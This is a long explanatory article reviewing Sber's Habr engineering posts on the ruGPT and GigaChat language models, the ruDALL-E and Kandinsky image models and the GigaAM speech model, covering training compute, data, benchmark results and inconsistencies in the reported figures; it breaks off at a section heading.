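# Sber's engineering posts on Habr about ruGPT, Kandinsky, GigaAM and GigaChat

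## Sber's blogs on Habr and the ruGPT posts, 2020 to 2023

Sber, Russia's largest bank, trains its own artificial intelligence models, and since 2020 its engineers have described that work in posts on Habr, a Russian-language site for technical articles. The posts cover ruGPT and GigaChat, which write text; Kandinsky, which makes pictures; and GigaAM, which transcribes speech. The engineers wrote a Habr post about ruGPT-3 in 2020 and a formal paper about it in 2023. Sber released its flagship text model in July 2026, as Mitchell reported in *Sber launches GigaChat 3.5 Ultra as open source AI* (2026). The developers still refer readers to a Habr article for details in the model card for *GigaChat 3.5 Ultra*, the description published beside the downloadable model.

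### Habr, and why a bank writes there

Habr opened in 2006. Anyone can read it, but writers must register. Users vote on one another, which gives each user a score called karma. Habr says karma shows the community's attitude to a user. Users need positive karma to publish.

Companies pay Habr for their blogs. Habr's *2022 Pricing Plans for Blogs* (2022) lists services including branding, reader tracking and a review of a new customer's first article. In May 2022 Habr counted 350 companies with blogs and 11 million readers a month, and promised customers that specialists would see their "friendly and modern IT team". A Sber post is therefore partly an advertisement to programmers, and its writers choose what to report. Readers can comment below the post, and according to Habr's help pages, nobody can delete another user's comment. Habr also says there that the comments are often more useful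 than the article.

Two parts of the bank, SberDevices and Sber AI, wrote the posts on ruGPT. SberDevices makes Sber's voice assistants and later developed GigaChat. Its researchers sign their papers as SaluteDevices. Sber AI, called Sberbank.AI in 2020, is the research unit that developed Kandinsky.

Sber wants language models partly to handle paperwork. In a 2022 Habr article about extracting names and sums of money from documents, Sber engineers pointed to the mass of text that a bank with roughly 16,500 offices and more than 250,000 employees has to process. Sber also wants them for its voice assistants, which have to hold a conversation in Russian. The bank expects a financial return as well. In RUSSOFT's *Russia's largest lender Sberbank expects AI profit expansion*, Alexander Vedyakhin, the bank's first deputy chairman, estimated that every 15 roubles spent on AI in internal processes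 bring in around 100 roubles of extra income. He conceded that AI spending is hard to separate from other IT spending.

### Tokens, base models and GPU-days

A language model processes text as tokens, pieces that are often shorter than a word, and learns to predict the next one. In the first stage, pretraining, developers run the model on a very large body of text and repeatedly adjust its parameters, the numbers that make up the model, to make the actual next token more probable. This produces a base model, which only continues text.

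The ruGPT-3 repository's description, copied in Ecosyste.ms' *Russian GPT-3 models*, includes an example of the model's output. Given the words "Alexander Sergeyevich Pushkin was born in", the model continued with the correct year, 1799, but then described both of the poet's parents as serfs, although Pushkin was a nobleman. The sentences are fluent, but nothing in pretraining checks them against the facts. A chatbot needs a further stage of training, on examples of requests and good answers, which turns the base model into an instruct model.

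A GPU-day is one graphics processor running for one day. It is a crude unit of effort because newer chips do more work in a day than older ones.

### The ruGPT-3 post

After OpenAI's GPT-3 drew wide attention for its work in English, Sber's management set aside computing time to train a Russian counterpart. An experimental machine learning department at SberDevices and a language group at Sberbank.AI led the project jointly, and the language group also cleaned the data. SberCloud, the bank's cloud company, maintained the computer. The engineers described the project in Sberbank's post *Sber has released the Russian-language model GPT-3 Large with 760 million parameters*.

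Sber's engineers began by noting that the smallest GPT-3 design (125 million parameters) would take about six months to train on a single Nvidia V100, then a standard professional chip, and the largest (175 billion) almost 500 years. Renting the hardware for the largest would cost over a billion roubles. Sber had its own supercomputer, Christofari, in service since 2019, with 75 nodes of 16 V100s each, 1,200 chips in all, joined by a fast network. The engineers wrote that the smallest model takes a few hours to train on Christofari. This is consistent with the single-chip estimate, since six months is about 180 GPU-days, and 1,200 chips sharing that work perfectly would finish in under four hours. In practice the team never had the whole machine, because other groups were using part of it for vision and speech models.

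The usual way to train on many chips is to put a full copy of the model on each and give each copy different text, but larger models don't fit on one chip. Christofari's V100s had 32 GB of memory each. In a common training setup, every parameter needs about 16 bytes, for the parameter itself, the next correction to it and the running averages that the training algorithm keeps. A model with 1.5 billion parameters therefore fills about 24 GB before the chip has stored any intermediate results. The engineers found PyTorch's standard tool for distributed training unsuitable and turned to Nvidia's Megatron-LM and Microsoft's DeepSpeed. DeepSpeed let them split both the model and the training algorithm's stored values across several chips. This allowed larger batches and, they wrote, models with more than 1.5 billion parameters without a lot of extra code.

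The largest model in the post has only 760 million parameters, though, and would have fitted on one chip. In the repository's description, the developers say they trained that model with Transformers, a simpler library, and mention Megatron and DeepSpeed only for its larger successor. Either the team retrained the smaller models later or the post describes tools that were useful mainly for the larger model.

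For data, the two teams assembled more than 600 GB of text. They named most of the sources:

- a large collection of Russian literature
- the Russian and English Wikipedias
- news sites and question-and-answer sites
- the public sections of Pikabu, a Russian discussion site
- a popular science portal and a banking portal
- Omnia Russica, a ready-made corpus of Russian
- GitHub and Stack Overflow, added so that the model could handle program code

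The corpus contained roughly nine times as much Russian as other languages, while OpenAI's had been 93% English. The engineers also said they had cleaned the text heavily and removed duplicates. They did not give the size of any single source or report how much text the cleaning removed, so an outsider could not rebuild the corpus from the post.

The later paper, *A Family of Pretrained Transformer Language Models for Russian* (Zmitrovich, Abramov and colleagues, 2023), describes a different corpus for ruGPT-3. It gives the size as 450 GB and lists Wikipedia, news, books and a filtered Russian part of C4, a public collection of web pages, but not Pikabu, GitHub or Stack Overflow. Cleaning could explain a drop from 600 GB to 450 GB, but it is unlikely to explain the different sources. More likely, the two texts describe different training runs under one name. Readers can't tell from either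 text whether a downloaded ruGPT-3 was trained on GitHub data.

The engineers gave more detail about attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each token to earlier ones. Dense attention compares every token with all the tokens before it. For GPT-3's window of 2,048 tokens, that makes about 2.1 million pairs, and doubling the window quadruples the number. Sparse attention saves work by skipping most of the pairs. OpenAI had written that GPT-3 alternates dense and sparse layers but hadn't given the exact order, so Sber's team trained the 760-million-parameter model with and without sparse layers, along with an all-dense model of 350 million parameters. The all-dense models were baselines for measuring how much accuracy is lost with sparse attention. The engineers called the dense 760-million-parameter model the most powerful of the three, but the text of the post contains no scores.

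All three models went online for a competition. In one category, participants had to make the model write school-leaving essays in Russian, history, literature and social studies.

The post briefly describes how Sber limited what Joy, one of its voice assistant's characters, could say. Joy already used a smaller GPT-2-type model for small talk, and a ranking mechanism picked the most interesting of the model's candidate replies. For the most sensitive questions, the engineers wrote rules called microintents that led to controlled answers, and they trained another model to dodge provocative questions. Both safeguards were separate from the language model, which the engineers had trained on Russian literature and a special set of dialogues. A year later, Sber moved Joy and a second character, Athena, to the 760-million-parameter ruGPT-3, according to *Sber Switches Salute Voice Assistants to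 Russian GPT-3 Model* (2021).

### From ruGPT-3 XL to ruGPT-3.5

The larger successor was ruGPT-3 XL, with 1.3 billion parameters and sparse attention. According to SberDevices' brief *rugpt3xl* model card, the team trained the model for four passes over a dataset of 80 billion tokens with sequences of 512 tokens, then for one more pass with sequences of 2,048. Training took about 10 days on 256 GPUs.

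In 2023 Sber published ruGPT-3.5, a model ten times the size, with 13 billion parameters. It was the base model for GigaChat, the chatbot Sber had opened to a small circle of testers that April. At the time, Sber's chief executive, Herman Gref, described GigaChat to the press as "a breakthrough for the larger universe of Russian technology" (The Moscow Times, 2023). *Sber opened access to the ruGPT-3.5 model*, a short notice on prog.world, mentions the MIT licence, which lets developers use the model in commercial products. Sber kept GigaChat itself, the instruct model, closed.

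The fullest account of the training is in MERA's *ruGPT-3.5 13B* (2024), an entry on a public leaderboard for Russian language models. The team trained the model for three passes over the main dataset, which took about 45 days on 512 V100 GPUs, and then for about 20 more days on 200 of the newer A100s, with extra code and legal documents. They removed duplicate texts by comparing 64-bit fingerprints. They also ran each document through an ordinary file compressor and discarded any that shrank to almost nothing, since these are usually one phrase repeated, or that hardly shrank, since these are usually gibberish.

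Multiplying chips by days puts all these runs on one scale. The figures for the three smallest models come from Zmitrovich and colleagues.

| Model | Parameters | Training run | GPU-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| ruGPT-3 Small | 125 million | 7 days on 32 V100s | 224 |
| ruGPT-3 Medium | 355 million | 16 days on 64 V100s | 1,024 |
| ruGPT-3 Large | 760 million | 16 days on 128 V100s | 2,048 |
| ruGPT-3 XL | 1.3 billion | 10 days on 256 GPUs | 2,560 |
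| ruGPT-3.5, main training | 13 billion | 45 days on 512 V100s | 23,040 |
| ruGPT-3.5, further training | 13 billion | 20 days on 200 A100s | 4,000 |

The figure in the row for ruGPT-3 Large is less certain than it looks. The repository's description lists 14 days on 128 chips plus a few days on 16, which gives about the same total as the row. But MERA (2024) lists both 14 days on 128 chips and 16 days on 32 for the same model, and the second pair gives only 512 GPU-days. Somebody probably mistyped the number of chips.

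### How much text did ruGPT-3.5 read?

The ruGPT-3.5 entry contains a larger error. It gives the dataset's size as 300 billion tokens under training and 300 GB under data. The ruGPT-3 figures show why these can't both be right.

The team reported 80 billion tokens for ruGPT-3. Zmitrovich and colleagues describe this as the total used in training, but the repository's description gives it as the size of the dataset, which the model was trained on for several passes. The repository's description must be right. If 80 billion were the total over four passes, the 450 GB corpus would hold 20 billion tokens of more than 22 bytes each. A Cyrillic letter takes two bytes, so the average token would be about eleven letters long, longer than most Russian words.

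With 80 billion tokens in the dataset, the average token is 5.6 bytes if the corpus is 450 GB and 7.5 bytes if it is 600 GB. That is three or four Russian letters, which is plausible for a piece of a word. At the same ratios, 300 GB of text would contain between 40 and 53 billion tokens. For it to contain 300 billion, the average token would have to be one byte, or half a letter. The release notice also gives the 300 GB figure, so most likely someone wrote "tokens" where they meant gigabytes.

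The computing time fits the smaller token count less well. By a standard rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. Three passes over 300 billion tokens would have run the V100s at about 28% of their top speed, which is respectable for a large run. Three passes over 40 to 53 billion tokens would have run them at only 4% or 5%, which is poor, but the same calculation for ruGPT-3 XL gives only about 9%, so this team's runs may have been slow. Although the hardware could have processed 300 billion tokens, that many would not have fit in 300 GB of files.

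If the smaller figure is correct, Sber's main training of ruGPT-3.5 used about 120 to 160 billion tokens, counting repeats. Meta trained its Llama 2 models, released the same year, on two trillion.

### How the model fared

MERA, the benchmark behind the leaderboard, is a set of 21 Russian-language tests for language models. They cover logic, arithmetic, general knowledge, program code, school-leaving exams and ethics, and the total score is an average that excludes the ethics tests. The organisers keep the answers to the scored tests private so that nobody can train on them. Fenogenova, Chervyakov and colleagues (2024) tested 19 open models on the benchmark in their paper *MERA*. ruGPT-3.5 got low marks, and 16 of the paper's 20 authors worked at SaluteDevices, the company that trained it.

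On a scale of 0 to 100, ruGPT-3.5 scored 20.8 overall, barely above the 20.5 for random answers. Llama 2, also with 13 billion parameters, scored 36.8, the 7-billion-parameter Mistral scored 40.0, and people scored 88.7. On ruMMLU, a multiple-choice exam across dozens of school and university subjects, ruGPT-3.5 got 24.6% right, compared with 25.8% for guessing. In simple arithmetic, ruGPT-3.5 scored 2.9% and Llama 2 scored 91.1%.

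Poor instruction-following in base models does not excuse ruGPT-3.5's results, because the evaluators also tested Llama 2 and Mistral as base models. For multiple-choice questions, they calculate the probability a model assigns to each option and take the likeliest, so untidy answers don't lower its score. A second run in September 2024, on a newer version of the benchmark, changed little. MERA's *ruGPT-3.5* (2024) records a total of 0.213, a ruMMLU score of 0.262 and 517th place.

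A base model can still be a good starting point for a chatbot, and researchers outside SberDevices tested this. In *Accessible Russian large language models*, Kosenko, Kuratov and Zharikova (2023) turned several base models into instruct models for Russian with LoRA, a low-compute method that leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. They used two sets of examples. The first was Saiga, a Russian collection generated with OpenAI's models, whose terms rule out commercial use. The second was their own set of about 250,000 dialogues in Russian and English, with most of the Russian ones machine-translated. GPT-4 then scored the models' answers out of 10 on a Russian version of MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions.

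Llama 2, though trained mostly on English, was a better base for a Russian chatbot than ruGPT-3.5. After training on Saiga, ruGPT-3.5 scored 3.23, while Llama 2 scored 5.04 at the same size and 4.19 at 7 billion parameters. Even the original LLaMA, also at 7 billion, scored 3.65. On the researchers' own data, ruGPT-3.5 tied at 2.18 with XGLM, a multilingual model about a third of its size. The researchers counted only 26 billion Russian tokens among Llama 2's two trillion training tokens, fewer than ruGPT-3.5 had by any estimate.

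Kosenko and colleagues also put the same questions to GigaChat, which scored 4.03. Sber's own instruction training evidently improved ruGPT-3.5 more than Saiga's did, but GigaChat still scored slightly below a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 that anyone could tune at home. Small gaps in this table are weak evidence, because the only judge was a language model and the questions began as machine translations. These limitations matter less for the large gap between GigaChat and ChatGPT, which scored 8.07.

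Hobbyists used the model anyway. In prog.world's *Additional training ruGPT-3.5 13B with LoRA*, a user explains how to turn it into a chatbot by training it on about 59,000 example conversations, using scripts from the project behind Saiga. The user had to rewrite one script because it worked only with LLaMA's architecture. The training took around 26 hours on one RTX 4090 gaming card, or about one GPU-day, compared with the 27,000 GPU-days Sber had already used.

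## The ruDALL-E, Kandinsky and GigaAM posts

In November 2021 Sber released ruDALL-E, which generates images from Russian captions. It recreated DALL-E, which OpenAI had described earlier that year but not released. In Serokell's *How Sber Built ruDALL-E*, Sergei Markov, head of experimental machine learning at SberDevices, said that most of the developers had worked on ruGPT-3 and that they started from its training code. The developers published their technical report as a Habr post, which Sber AI's *ruDALL-E Malevich (XL)* model card links to.

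### Drawing one token at a time

A transformer, the kind of network behind ruGPT-3, works on tokens, so the team first had to turn pictures into tokens. They used an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which an encoder compresses a picture and a decoder rebuilds it. Sber's version, Sber-VQGAN, divides a 256 by 256 pixel picture into a 32 by 32 grid and represents each cell with one of 8,192 learned codes, so the picture becomes a sequence of 1,024 tokens.

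Budennyy, Lazarev and colleagues (2022) explain in *Eco2AI* that the caption takes up to 128 tokens and the picture's tokens follow it in the same sequence. The team trained the transformer on 120 million captioned pictures. To draw a new picture, the transformer reads a caption and adds image tokens one at a time, row by row. It picks each token at random from the likelier candidates, so the same caption gives a different picture each time. The decoder then turns the finished grid of tokens into pixels.

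Many of these pictures are poor, so the program draws several and ranks them with ruCLIP, a separate network that converts captions and pictures into lists of numbers called embeddings. A caption and a picture that match get similar embeddings. The program keeps the pictures whose embeddings are closest to the caption's, and another network enlarges them to 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. Markov recalled that the team measured progress by asking for cats, and that one early cat had three ears. When a picture included writing, the model drew shapes that only resembled letters.

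The team trained two sizes, Malevich with 1.3 billion parameters and Kandinsky with 12 billion. Sber AI gives the training times in the model card. Kandinsky took 37 days on 512 V100s (18,944 GPU-days) and then 11 days on 128 V100s (1,408 GPU-days), for a total of 20,352 GPU-days. Malevich took 3,904, which brings the project to 24,256 GPU-days, more than nine times the figure for ruGPT-3 XL. Markov called it the largest computing project in Russia so far.

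If each chip drew its full 300 watts, the project used about 175,000 kilowatt-hours. Budennyy and colleagues introduced a program that tracks the energy use of AI training. They tried it on both models, but only in short runs. Adapting Kandinsky to draw emoji, for example, took 24.5 kilowatt-hours.

Sber at first released only the smaller model, under a licence that permits commercial use. The page for the *ruDALL-E* software package listed Kandinsky as "soon". Kandinsky came out in June 2022, according to the history of the model family in *Kandinsky 5.0* (2025), a report by the team now called Kandinsky Lab.

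Reddit users were soon trying Malevich. Wiskkey's *New text-to-image AI models ruDALL-E* linked to the Habr post and a machine translation of it, and included a growing list of ready-to-run programs others had made from the model. A reader, theRIAA, asked the model for an armchair in the shape of an avocado, a request OpenAI had made famous with DALL-E. Each picture took 4.6 minutes on an older Nvidia chip. The reader called the results "pretty groundbreaking" and good enough to inspire product designers.

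Wiskkey also posted about the release on a machine learning forum, in a second thread titled *Text-to-image models ruDALL-E Kandinsky (XXL)*. One user shared a program that translated English captions into Russian before passing them to the model. Another asked how the model was trained, and Wiskkey replied only that they had no connection with Sber.

### Kandinsky's move to diffusion

ruDALL-E could not go back and correct a token once it had drawn it. For the next generation, Sber AI switched to diffusion, which works on the whole picture at once. In training, the developers add random noise to pictures and teach a network to predict the noise. To draw, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little of what the network predicts at each step, often for about 50 steps, with the caption steering the predictions. Latent diffusion does all this on a compressed version of the picture,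 which saves a great deal of computing, and a decoder produces the pixels at the end.

Sber's first diffusion model was Kandinsky 2.0, which it trained on a billion captioned pictures and released in November 2022. Kandinsky 2.1 followed in April 2023, with a Habr post linked from ai-forever's *Kandinsky 2* repository. The measurements here come from *Kandinsky* (Razzhigaev, Shakhmatov and colleagues, 2023).

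Kandinsky 2.1 added an image prior. CLIP, the OpenAI network that ruCLIP imitates, gives a caption and a matching picture similar but not identical embeddings. The prior estimates the matching picture's embedding from the caption's. The diffusion network then generates the picture from this estimate and a second embedding of the caption from a multilingual text model.

Razzhigaev and colleagues compared several kinds of prior using two automatic scores. FID measures how much a set of generated pictures differs statistically from a set of real photographs, so lower is better. The CLIP score measures how well each picture fits its caption, so higher is better.

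| Prior | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.92 | 0.256 |
| Linear (a single layer) | 8.03 | 0.261 |
| Residual (18 blocks) | 8.61 | 0.249 |
| Diffusion (a 20-layer transformer) | 9.86 | 0.287 |

The paper's headline result is an FID of 8.03, the best among the open models it compares. The two ruDALL-E models had scored 20.0 and 15.4, and Stable Diffusion 2.1, the best-known open rival, scored 8.59. Kandinsky scored 8.03 with the linear prior, but the human judges preferred the diffusion prior, which the researchers also used to compare Kandinsky with its competitors in a blind test with 5,000 votes. With the diffusion prior, Kandinsky's FID is 9.86, which is worse than Stable Diffusion's.

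So no version of the model had both the record score and the judges' preference. In *Kandinsky 5.0*, the team still writes that version 2.1 beat Stable Diffusion 2.1 on FID, without mentioning the choice of prior. Sber published version 2.2 with a diffusion prior.

For Kandinsky 3.0, released in November 2023, the team dropped the image prior and used most of the model's parameters to interpret the caption. *Kandinsky 3.0 Technical Report* (Arkhipkin, Filatov and colleagues, 2023) describes a model of 11.9 billion parameters, of which 8.6 billion are in a text encoder taken from a Google language model. The team combined large public collections of captioned pictures with about 150 million pairs of their own. Their pictures from the web included almost nothing about Russian culture, so they gathered and labelled 200,000 more of Soviet and Russian cartoons, famous people and places.

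Sber's team trained the model in five stages of rising resolution, first on 104 A100s and later on 416. They list the number of steps and the batch size for each stage. The batch size must be per GPU for the totals to make sense, which would mean training used about 2.7 billion images, counting repeats. They don't list how many days each stage took, so we can't calculate GPU-days from the list as we can from the ruDALL-E figures.

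Arkhipkin and colleagues report that people comparing pictures side by side found version 3.0 better at following captions than its predecessors. They also made a version that needs only four steps and runs almost 20 times as fast. They wrote that it kept the visual quality but followed captions less well.

Sber released Kandinsky 5.0 in November 2025, the same month as new GigaChat models. It consists of six models, with 2 to 19 billion parameters, that generate and edit images or generate videos of up to 10 seconds. The team published the code and weights, including weights from intermediate stages of training. They collected more than 500 million images and 250 million video scenes, and people with training in art or film helped choose a much smaller set for the final stages of training.

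Attention over video takes a lot of computation because every frame adds tokens. The team's method resembles the sparse attention of ruGPT-3, except that the pattern changes with the content. It groups tokens into blocks of 64, uses little computation to estimate which pairs of blocks matter, and computes attention only for those pairs. It skips about 90% of the work and makes training and generation up to 2.7 times as fast.

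The team also collected about 65,000 judgements from 44 trained raters to compare the smallest video model with OpenAI's Sora. Five raters saw each of 1,002 pairs of videos, or about 5,000 viewings in total, so each viewing must have produced about 13 answers to separate questions. The raters agreed with one another about 71% of the time.

The largest Kandinsky model beat Google's Veo 3 on visual quality and motion but clearly lost on following the prompt. The smallest model showed the same pattern against Wan, a family of open Chinese models. Raters judged visual quality without seeing the prompt, so an attractive video of the wrong thing could still win on that measure. Veo would have been the better choice for someone who needed a particular scene.

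### The GigaAM post

SberDevices' engineers explained their training method in more practical detail in their 2024 Habr post on GigaAM, a speech model. An English copy survives on prog.world under the title *class of open models for speech processing*. Transcribed speech is expensive because several people have to check each recording, while untranscribed speech is plentiful. The engineers therefore pretrained a network on 50,000 hours of untranscribed Russian speech, then tuned it on about 2,000 hours with transcripts.

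They pretrained it with wav2vec 2.0, a method from Facebook's researchers. A first set of layers turns the sound into a series of short segments, and the program hides some of them. From the surrounding sound, the main network produces a vector $c_j$ for each hidden segment $j$. It must then pick out the segment's true code, $q_j$, from a set $Q$ that also contains wrong codes. The loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is

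$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(c_j, q_j)/\kappa)}{\sum_{\tilde{q} \in Q} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(c_j, \tilde{q})/\kappa)}$$

Here sim is the cosine similarity of two vectors, and κ controls how strongly small differences in similarity count. The fraction is the probability that the network gives to the right code. With 100 wrong codes, a network that guessed at random would give the right code a probability of 1/101, for a loss of about 4.6, while a network that was certain and correct would have a loss of zero. To guess well, the network must learn which sounds follow one another in Russian, which later helps with transcription.

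The network is a Conformer with about 240 million parameters. It uses attention to capture relations across a whole recording and convolution to capture patterns in neighbouring sounds. For transcription, the engineers added a simple output layer trained with CTC, a method that assigns each moment of sound a letter or a blank and then merges the repeats. Their published settings list a space and 32 of the 33 Russian letters, leaving out ё, which Russians usually write as е.

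The engineers published the full configuration for this tuning stage, including the learning rate, and named the four public collections they used. Golos, Sber's own collection, made up 60% of the mix, SOVA 20%, and Common Voice and Russian LibriSpeech 10% each. Tuning took about three days on 64 V100s, or about 192 GPU-days. A well-equipped laboratory could repeat the tuning from the published weights, but not the pretraining, because the engineers described the 50,000 hours only as varied Russian data and didn't give the training time.

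The usual measure of transcription accuracy is word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words in the correct text. To lower it, the engineers had the tuned model transcribe about 5,700 more hours of speech, then trained it further on a mix in which these transcripts had a weight of 15%. This technique, pseudo-labelling, cut the error rate on their validation set from 8.0% to 7.5%.

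They then compared GigaAM with two open models on seven test sets. On average, it made 20% fewer errors than Nvidia's NeMo Conformer-RNNT and 37% fewer than OpenAI's Whisper-large-v3. Both of those models had more elaborate output stages that use knowledge of the language, which makes the result more impressive. But the tests included recordings from Golos and Russian LibriSpeech, and GigaAM had been tuned on other parts of the same collections, whereas OpenAI built Whisper for general use in many languages. OpenSTT is the fairer test because the engineers kept it out of the tuning data, but an average over all seven sets doesn't show how far GigaAM leads on it, if at all.

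### Later versions of GigaAM

Sber has since changed the pretraining method and greatly increased the data. The first three rows below follow the *GigaAM* repository page.

| Version | Date | Pretraining method | Untranscribed speech (hours) | Transcribed speech (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v1 | April 2024 | wav2vec 2.0 | 50,000 | 2,000 |
| v2 | December 2024 | HuBERT-CTC | 50,000 | 2,000 |
| v3 | November 2025 | HuBERT-CTC | 700,000 | 4,000 |
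| Multilingual | July 2026 | HuBERT-style | 2 million | 50,000 |

HuBERT replaces the choice among codes with a simpler task. The developers sort short stretches of sound into clusters, and the network predicts which cluster each hidden stretch belongs to. In English tests with ten minutes of transcribed speech, *HuBERT* (2021) reports error rates just 0.1 to 0.6 percentage points lower than wav2vec 2.0's.

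*GigaAM* (Kutsakov, Maximenko and colleagues, 2025) describes how Sber's team improved on the idea by clustering the outputs of a model that could already transcribe Russian, so the clusters reflected what people were saying more than how it sounded. After tuning on all 2,000 hours of transcribed speech, the new method had an error rate of 3.35%, compared with 3.66% for ordinary HuBERT and 4.62% for wav2vec 2.0. The gap was much wider after tuning on only two hours, when the error rates were 7.41%, 16.70% and 19.38%, respectively.

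The two-hour result is less remarkable than it looks. The paper reports a 4.62% error rate for the model that supplied the clusters, the same as for the wav2vec 2.0 model tuned on all 2,000 hours. The new model had therefore already learned indirectly from the transcripts of those 2,000 hours.

Kutsakov and colleagues also raised the claimed lead over Whisper from 37% to nearly 50%. The model had improved, but the tests had also changed. The new comparison leaves out OpenSTT, and all three of its test sets come from collections used in tuning. The lead is largest on distant speech from Golos, where GigaAM's best version scored 3.9% and Whisper 16.6%. On Russian LibriSpeech the scores were 5.5% and 9.5%.

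The same researchers found that accuracy barely changed once they had more than 6,000 hours of untranscribed speech. Sber nevertheless used 700,000 hours for version 3. The model card for ai-sage's *GigaAM-v3* reports no gain on public tests but about 30% fewer errors on new kinds of speech, such as call-centre recordings. The developers had also added transcribed examples of these kinds of speech, so the extra untranscribed hours may not explain the improvement.

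Version 3 of GigaAM had an average error rate of 8.4% across five groups of tests, against 25.1% for Whisper. Almost half of that gap comes from disordered speech, where Whisper's error rate was 59.3% and GigaAM's was 19.2%. The developers also used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to compare punctuated transcripts, and it rated GigaAM's better than Whisper's by about 70 to 30.

*GigaAM Multilingual* (Kuzmenko, Maximenko and colleagues, 2026) extended the model to more than 70 languages in pretraining and tuned it to transcribe five: Russian, English, Kazakh, Kyrgyz and Uzbek. The team had only 26 hours of public transcribed Kyrgyz, so they generated 6,415 hours with a speech synthesiser. They also raised the share of Central Asian languages in pretraining from 8% to 25%, which cut the average error rate for Kyrgyz from 9.4% to 8.5% but raised it for English from 14.4% to 15.4%. On everyday Kyrgyz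 speech, the finished model had an error rate of 9.8%, compared with 25.0% for Meta's Omnilingual. Whisper, which doesn't support Kyrgyz, had a rate of 102.2%. The rate can exceed 100% because added words count as errors.

These researchers also tried to remove the advantage of familiar training data. They took the encoders of Whisper and Omnilingual, the parts that process sound, and tuned them on the same transcripts as GigaAM with the same simple output layer. On Russian, GigaAM's error rate averaged 4.6%, Whisper's 9.4% and Omnilingual's 11.8%. But this procedure made Whisper less accurate by discarding its own output stage. As OpenAI released it, Whisper averages 7.4% on the same three Russian test sets. The finished GigaAM model averages 4.7%, which is 37% fewer errors than the released Whisper, while the tuned comparison showed about half as many.

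The lead disappears on FLEURS, one of the three sets. ai-sage's *GigaAM Multilingual* model card lists 3.0% for the large model, 3.1% for Whisper and 4.4% for the compact model, even though Sber's team had included FLEURS in its tuning data. Sber made all these comparisons itself. They support a clear lead in Central Asian languages, but the size of the lead in Russian depends heavily on the recordings.

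## The GigaChat posts, 2023 to 2026

When Sber launched GigaChat in April 2023, it described NeONKA, the system behind the chatbot, as an ensemble of neural networks. It named two of them, ruGPT-3.5 for text and Kandinsky 2.1 for pictures. The Argentine newspaper El Litoral reported that people also supervised the system and gave it feedback.

According to Russian Search News, Herman Gref contrasted GigaChat's "open architecture" with the "Closed AI course" of its foreign rivals. At the launch, Sber promised to publish ruGPT-3.5 (www1.ru, 2023), but it kept the chatbot itself closed. That November, the bank announced a new language model for GigaChat. TASS reported that Sber's team compared the new model's answers with the old one's and found an overall quality gain of 23%. This figure means little without knowing which questions were asked and who judged the answers.

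### The GigaChat MAX post

In late 2024 the team introduced a new flagship, GigaChat MAX, on Habr. Prog.world has an English copy of the post, titled *GigaChat MAX*. The engineers had rebuilt the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, and measured how many characters the average token holds. Longer tokens make answers faster and cheaper because the model generates fewer of them. The table compares MAX with its predecessor, GigaChat-Pro.

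| Text | GigaChat-Pro | GigaChat MAX | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 3.571 | 4.085 | +14% |
| English | 4.069 | 4.377 | +8% |
| Python code | 3.552 | 4.247 | +20% |
| Go code | 2.466 | 2.920 | +18% |
| Mathematics | 1.283 | 1.271 | −1% |
| LaTeX | 2.146 | 1.794 | −16% |

A Russian answer of 1,000 characters now takes about 245 tokens instead of 280. The engineers wrote that they had paid special attention to code and LaTeX, the markup language for typesetting formulas, yet by their own figures the same LaTeX now takes about 20% more tokens. Someone may have swapped the old and new figures.

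*GigaChat Family* (2025), a later paper by the GigaChat team, doesn't settle this. The team built more than a hundred candidate tokenizers and compared some with foreign ones. The best candidate averaged 4.18 characters per token in Russian, against 3.40 for GPT-4o and 2.04 for GPT-4. On scientific papers it averaged 3.61, against 3.39 for GPT-4o, but such papers mix LaTeX with ordinary English, and the comparison leaves out GigaChat-Pro.

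The Habr post also deals with loops, in which a model keeps repeating a phrase. The engineers recalled that the first comment under one of their articles was about this fault. The usual remedies lower the probability of tokens that the answer already contains, or forbid any sequence of several tokens from appearing twice. Both can spoil good text, because a program has to reuse its variable names and a contract has to use the same terms throughout.

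The engineers wrote their own filter, which discourages repeated sequences more gently and adjusts as the answer grows. They added rules of thumb to leave code, legal documents and facts alone, and to let the model repeat itself when the user asks. They wrote that GigaChat no longer repeated itself unless asked, but they described the filter only in general terms and did not report how often loops occurred before and after. The problem came back in a later generation. A repost of the March 2026 release announcement, *Sber has released two open-source MoE models*, lists a new metric for detecting and reducing loops among the engineering highlights.

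### Mixture of experts

In an ordinary, "dense" network every parameter works on every token. A mixture of experts replaces large parts of the network with many smaller sub-networks, the experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. If $x$ is the vector for a token, such a layer computes

$$y = \sum_{i \in \text{shared}} E_i(x) + \sum_{i \in \text{top } k} g_i(x)\,E_i(x)$$

where $E_i$ is an expert and $g_i(x)$ is the router's score for it. The shared experts see every token, and only the $k$ experts with the highest scores join them. The model can store a lot of knowledge in its total parameters while computing with only the active ones.

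The GigaChat team tried this design in GigaChat-A3B, a small model it later published. The model has 20 billion parameters, of which 3.3 billion are active, and each of its expert layers has 2 shared experts and 64 others. In the team's experiments, it trained twice as fast as a dense model of about 8 billion parameters and answered with 40% less delay. It needs less computation but more memory, because all 20 billion parameters must be loaded, about two and a half times as many as in the dense model.

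A router can send most tokens to a few experts, leaving the others untrained. The team tracked how evenly the router spread tokens and added a penalty for imbalance. Tokens were spread too unevenly in the first layer, so the team used an ordinary dense block there.

The team also checked whether experts specialise. They counted how often each expert in each layer was active for every document in a public English collection. Documents on the same subject had similar counts, with clear groups for sport, cooking, biology and programming. When the team raised the router's scores for the "sport" experts, the model wrote about sport. They conceded that such steering can damage the model's language, but the result is good evidence that the router had learned something about subject matter.

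*GigaChat Family* also gives more detail about training data than any earlier Sber text on a language model. The web collection came to 4.4 trillion tokens, 64% English and 26% Russian, though the team calls the family "specifically designed" for Russian. The Russian part alone, over a trillion tokens, is more than 20 times the likely size of ruGPT-3.5's whole dataset. Books, papers and encyclopedias added 630 billion tokens, code 230 billion and synthetic (model-written) text only 9 billion. The team repeated the smaller sources during training, using the synthetic text nine times.

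The tokens read from each source add up to 8.3 trillion, but the text gives the total as 9.5 trillion in one place and about 10 trillion in another. The team also mentions "8k pre-training steps", but 8,000 steps at their batch size would cover only 134 billion tokens. Presumably "8k" was the length of the training texts, 8,192 tokens.

### Learning from preferences

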